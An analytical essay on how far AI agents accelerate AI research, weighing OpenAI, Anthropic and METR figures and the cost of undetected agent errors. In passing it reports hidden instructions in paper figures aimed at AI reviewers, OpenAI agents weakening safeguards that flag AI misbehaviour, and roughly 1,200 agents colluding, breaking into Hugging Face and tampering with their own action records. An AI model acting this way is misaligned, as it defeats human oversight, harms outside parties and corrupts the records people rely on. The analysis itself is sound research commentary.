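In theoretical computer science, researchers are producing arguments faster than people can check them. STOC is one of the field's leading conferences, and the public list for its 2027 edition, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contained 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions. If reviewers could barely manage 800, they would now have to do twice the work or spend half as long on each paper.

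The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the experimental rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

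Authors have to do extra work to make the video for each paper they submit, which should discourage them from sending in proofs they can't explain. The video doesn't establish that the proof is right, since people can sincerely explain a mistaken argument. AI reviewers could do some of the reviewing, but people may try to manipulate them. Torres cites a researcher who found, in the figures of published papers, hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a good assessment.

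A laboratory could ask its agents for machine-checked proofs instead of videos. Reviewers would then only have to check that the formal statement matched the intended claim and decide whether it was worth proving. Twice as many papers would still take twice as much work to review, but each paper would take far less time.

### How far this carries over to AI research

Some AI research can be checked in much the same way as mathematics and tested software. Agents can measure whether a new GPU kernel gives the same output in less time, and they can prove that an algorithm needs fewer operations. They can also test many changes to training code on small models. In this work, errors should delay parallel agents by little more than the time it takes to run the checks.

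Claims that a new training method will improve a frontier model are much harder to check. A method may work on small models and fail on large ones, so the only conclusive test may be a training run that takes months. Suppose one in ten proposed methods works at full scale, and a small test passes 90% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Two-thirds of the methods that pass will then fail at full scale. Adding agents increases the number of methods that pass but doesn't make the test more accurate.

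Mathematical results are also easier to combine than training methods. Two theorems remain true when a third proof uses both, but training methods that each help on their own may interfere with each other. If a laboratory can do only one large run, it has to test many changes together, and a disappointing result won't show which change caused it. Agents could try smaller combinations first, but ten changes have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so checking each change would take more work as agents proposed more.

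## What AI laboratories report about their own research

The most direct evidence comes from AI laboratories that already use agents for their own research, and OpenAI has published the most detail. *Research acceleration* (2026), its September report, says that in mid-August agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. OpenAI also announced that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

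### How often agents succeed

OpenAI released a follow-up under the same title in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

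Researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, so these tasks are not a random sample of AI research. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. They may also have started giving agents harder work, which would lower the rate. OpenAI warned that, because of such changes, the figures do not isolate progress in the agents' abilities.

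OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. In September it had used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have taken. It excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. By that method, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

The uncertain cases matter most for the argument about errors. Suppose an agent wrongly reports that a change to the training data helped, and nobody repeats the test. The classifier may find no evidence of the error, and would then either count the task as a success or leave it out. A false result that everyone believed would therefore not be counted as a failure.

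### What happens to failed attempts

In October, agents failed to complete 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but this is not the error rate in the shared-stock model. Some of those tasks succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In others, the code probably crashed or the agent gave up, so nobody could have mistaken the outcome for a finding.

A visible failure still takes a researcher's time. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task themselves whenever the agent fails. The table applies OpenAI's success rates to this example.

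| Task | Unaided success | Human time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours | 62% |
| Code for running finished models | 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |

If the check took an hour, using an agent for the last kind of task would waste time. In practice, a researcher can often correct an attempt or ask for another, which takes less time than starting again. The example still shows why an agent that usually fails can be useful for work that is quick to check but not for work that is slow to check.

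Failures that look like successes are more dangerous than obvious ones. If every failed two-to-four-hour task produced a plausible wrong answer, and researchers caught 80% of them, 19% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Researchers would have to catch about 96% to bring that share down to 5%. The true share is probably much lower than 19% because many failures are obvious, but OpenAI's success rates don't show how much lower.

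The 79% success rate at monitoring training runs also does not measure how often agents catch a problem. If nine runs in ten are healthy, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 90% of the time without catching any faulty runs. A laboratory would need to know separately how often the agent notices a faulty run and how often it raises a false alarm.

Agents also have trouble finding out why something failed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The paper's co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the shared-stock model, later experiments can expose a false result only if someone traces the failure back to it, and people have to do this tracing if agents are weak at it.

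Agents can also damage the checks themselves. OpenAI disclosed in an October incident report that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A more serious incident in July involved roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A laboratory that counts such agents as independent, or relies on their records to trace a mistake, could be badly misled.

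The July incident also delayed research by people who were not involved. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Until early August, most of the chip time for reinforcement learning on its Astra models went to testing new safety and security measures. The incident involved misconduct by agents rather than the spread of a false finding, but it shows that a failure in shared infrastructure can disrupt far more work than that of the agents that caused it.

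Human attention may become scarce as agents do more work. At 3.1 agent-days per human day, each researcher has about 25 hours of agent work to supervise per eight-hour day. If each hour of agent work takes five minutes to review, reviewing takes about two hours a day. Reviewing four times as much agent work would take the whole day, unless agents did some of the reviewing or researchers accepted more results without reading them.

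OpenAI could measure uncorrected errors by repeating a random sample of the results it accepted six months earlier and counting how many later projects had relied on the wrong ones. If it did this every few months, it would also see whether the share of wrong results rises with the number of agents. The indicators that Chan and colleagues want companies to report include how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running agents, but not accepted results that later turn out to be wrong.

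### Many more tokens, few more experiments

Naam cites OpenAI figures of 124 times as many tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times as many experiments, which seem to show very poor returns to extra agent work. Neither number is in the text of OpenAI's September report, although Naam may have taken them from its charts or from another release. In the text, OpenAI states only that experiments per active experimenter were higher in August than at any time since it began tracking in January 2025.

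Other data also show a steep rise in token use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in the research department produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at public prices in mid-August, and $2,400 in October. Part of the increase between August and October may come from a switch to more expensive models.

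If tokens measured research labour and experiments measured research speed, Naam's figures would imply a λ of only about 0.1. But token counts exaggerate the growth in labour, because researchers were using very few tokens at the start. Hours are a more realistic measure. If agents added almost nothing at first and now add 3.1 days of work to each human day, total labour has risen about fourfold, and a 1.6-fold rise in experiments would correspond to a λ of about 0.33. This estimate is still rough, because an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, and a laboratory can learn more from one well-designed experiment than from several poor ones.

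Failed attempts explain little of the gap between the growth in tokens and the growth in experiments. Tokens per experiment rose about 78-fold on Naam's figures. A laboratory that threw away every failure would need about 4.3 attempts per success at a 23% success rate, and about 2.2 at 46%. Because the success rate has been rising, the waste from visible failures should have shrunk while the gap grew.

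Uncorrected errors might increase the number of experiments, because agents that believed a false result could run more of them to build on it. The figures Naam cites are therefore a poor test of whether errors limit research.

A shortage of chips for experiments is a better explanation. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Some evidence comes from a security change on 7 August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems. In the following week, the chip allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose and made up about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. Some of these may have been worth much less than the ones they replaced, but a laboratory that was mainly short of ideas or labour would have left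 more of the chips idle. A backlog of untested ideas slows research, but it doesn't add false results to the shared record if researchers wait for the tests before building on an idea.

The chip shortage also makes it harder to attribute the 1.6-fold increase to agents. OpenAI's supply of computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents. The count also wouldn't show whether agents helped researchers choose better experiments or run them more efficiently.

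Agents use some tokens on work that isn't meant to produce experiments. OpenAI sorted agents' tokens by research activity and found notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. On several teams, fewer researchers took problems with their experiments to colleagues' office hours in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. An agent that fixes a broken configuration saves a colleague's time without increasing the number of experiments.

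Checking could account for a large part of the growth too. Monitoring a run and reading another agent's code are both forms of checking. But OpenAI's classification has no main phase for verification among its six, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. An agent that tests its own code may be counted under building, and one that reruns a suspicious result may be counted under analysis. Without a separate count, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the work is checking or whether that share grows with the number of agents.

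Duplicated work is just as hard to measure. More researchers now run four or more agents at once, and some of those agents may be trying the same thing. The duplication can be deliberate, since a second attempt is useful when the first has roughly even odds of failing. Two teams that unknowingly test the same idea gain much less. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by comparing each experiment's purpose with the purposes of experiments already in its logs.

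### Faster progress in pretraining

Experiments and tokens are inputs to research, but a ceiling on effective scale should show up in the output. In November OpenAI released data on one measure of output, the loss of its models after pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this measure as a common one for AI developers. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

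In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

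This is evidence that errors have not yet stopped OpenAI's research from speeding up. If errors had put a ceiling on the company's useful research effort in 2025, and nothing else had changed, progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Instead it sped up during a year in which agents went from a minor aid to doing more hours of work than people.

The extra agents did not necessarily cause the acceleration. Their contribution could have reached a limit while better models, better ideas from people or larger training runs drove progress. A laboratory that trains a bigger model on more data normally gets a lower loss even if it has discovered nothing new.

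Agents are also unlikely to have caused the break itself, given its timing. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used them only modestly, and agents did not work more total hours than people until the summer. Much of the research behind a model released in February must have been done in 2025. Agents could have contributed more to later models, but the graph shows only a few of those.

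The forum user gw offers an explanation that does not depend on agents. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. An OpenAI executive had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, in similar terms. In gw's account, the company could then use computing power it had not yet exploited for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis that any other explanation has to beat.

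The data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier. OpenAI's progress over that period came mostly from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. This partly explains why scores improved slowly before the break, and it makes the later speed look more dramatic.

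Measurement problems could also exaggerate the change. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of text is small. The data may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it would distort the comparison with the oldest models more than it would distort the fall in 2026.

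Loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful, so a laboratory could make great progress that its loss did not show. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

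According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers found that the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they turn additional output tokens into better answers. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much faster AI research as a whole is going.

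### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has published different measures of automation. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The 26% is a share of all research and development, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers gave to AI.

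Neither figure measures how much faster research became. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any human time, and gave no help with the rest, each researcher could do about 1.35 times as much work. The true gain is probably larger because AI also helps with the remaining 74%, but researchers spend some of the time they save supervising AI and correcting mistakes.

METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, with perhaps 80% of it due to AI, comes closer to measuring output. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that this gives AI too much credit. More productive researchers would have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He illustrates the point with a model by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

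software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (chips for experiments)^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for the additional chips. If we split a twofold acceleration the way the AI Futures Project did, AI's own contribution falls from a factor of 1.7 to less than 1.4.

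The results are partly and indirectly due to AI if Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, but not if it would have added them anyway. Either way, a laboratory that gained a million more agents without more chips for experiments would get a smaller speedup than Anthropic's history suggests.

We can apply the same equation to a survey of OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. If all that computing power is used for experiments, losing 30% of it would reduce progress by about 15%, so the agents must be worth a speedup of about 1.17. The answer about staff implies a speedup of about 1.32. Both estimates rely on hypothetical choices and a simple model, but they are far below what the growth in tokens might suggest. Researchers presumably took into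 account the time they spend on agents' mistakes, so these are net speedups.

Anthropic's acceleration may have a cause other than AI agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this could be the same advance in training, reaching Anthropic a year later. If so, the data provide little evidence about the value of agents, and even less about the effect of their errors.

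Google has disclosed less about its own research. Chan and colleagues quote a statement that Google uses AI, to different degrees, in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. The statement doesn't include a success rate or any information about how much faster the work has become.
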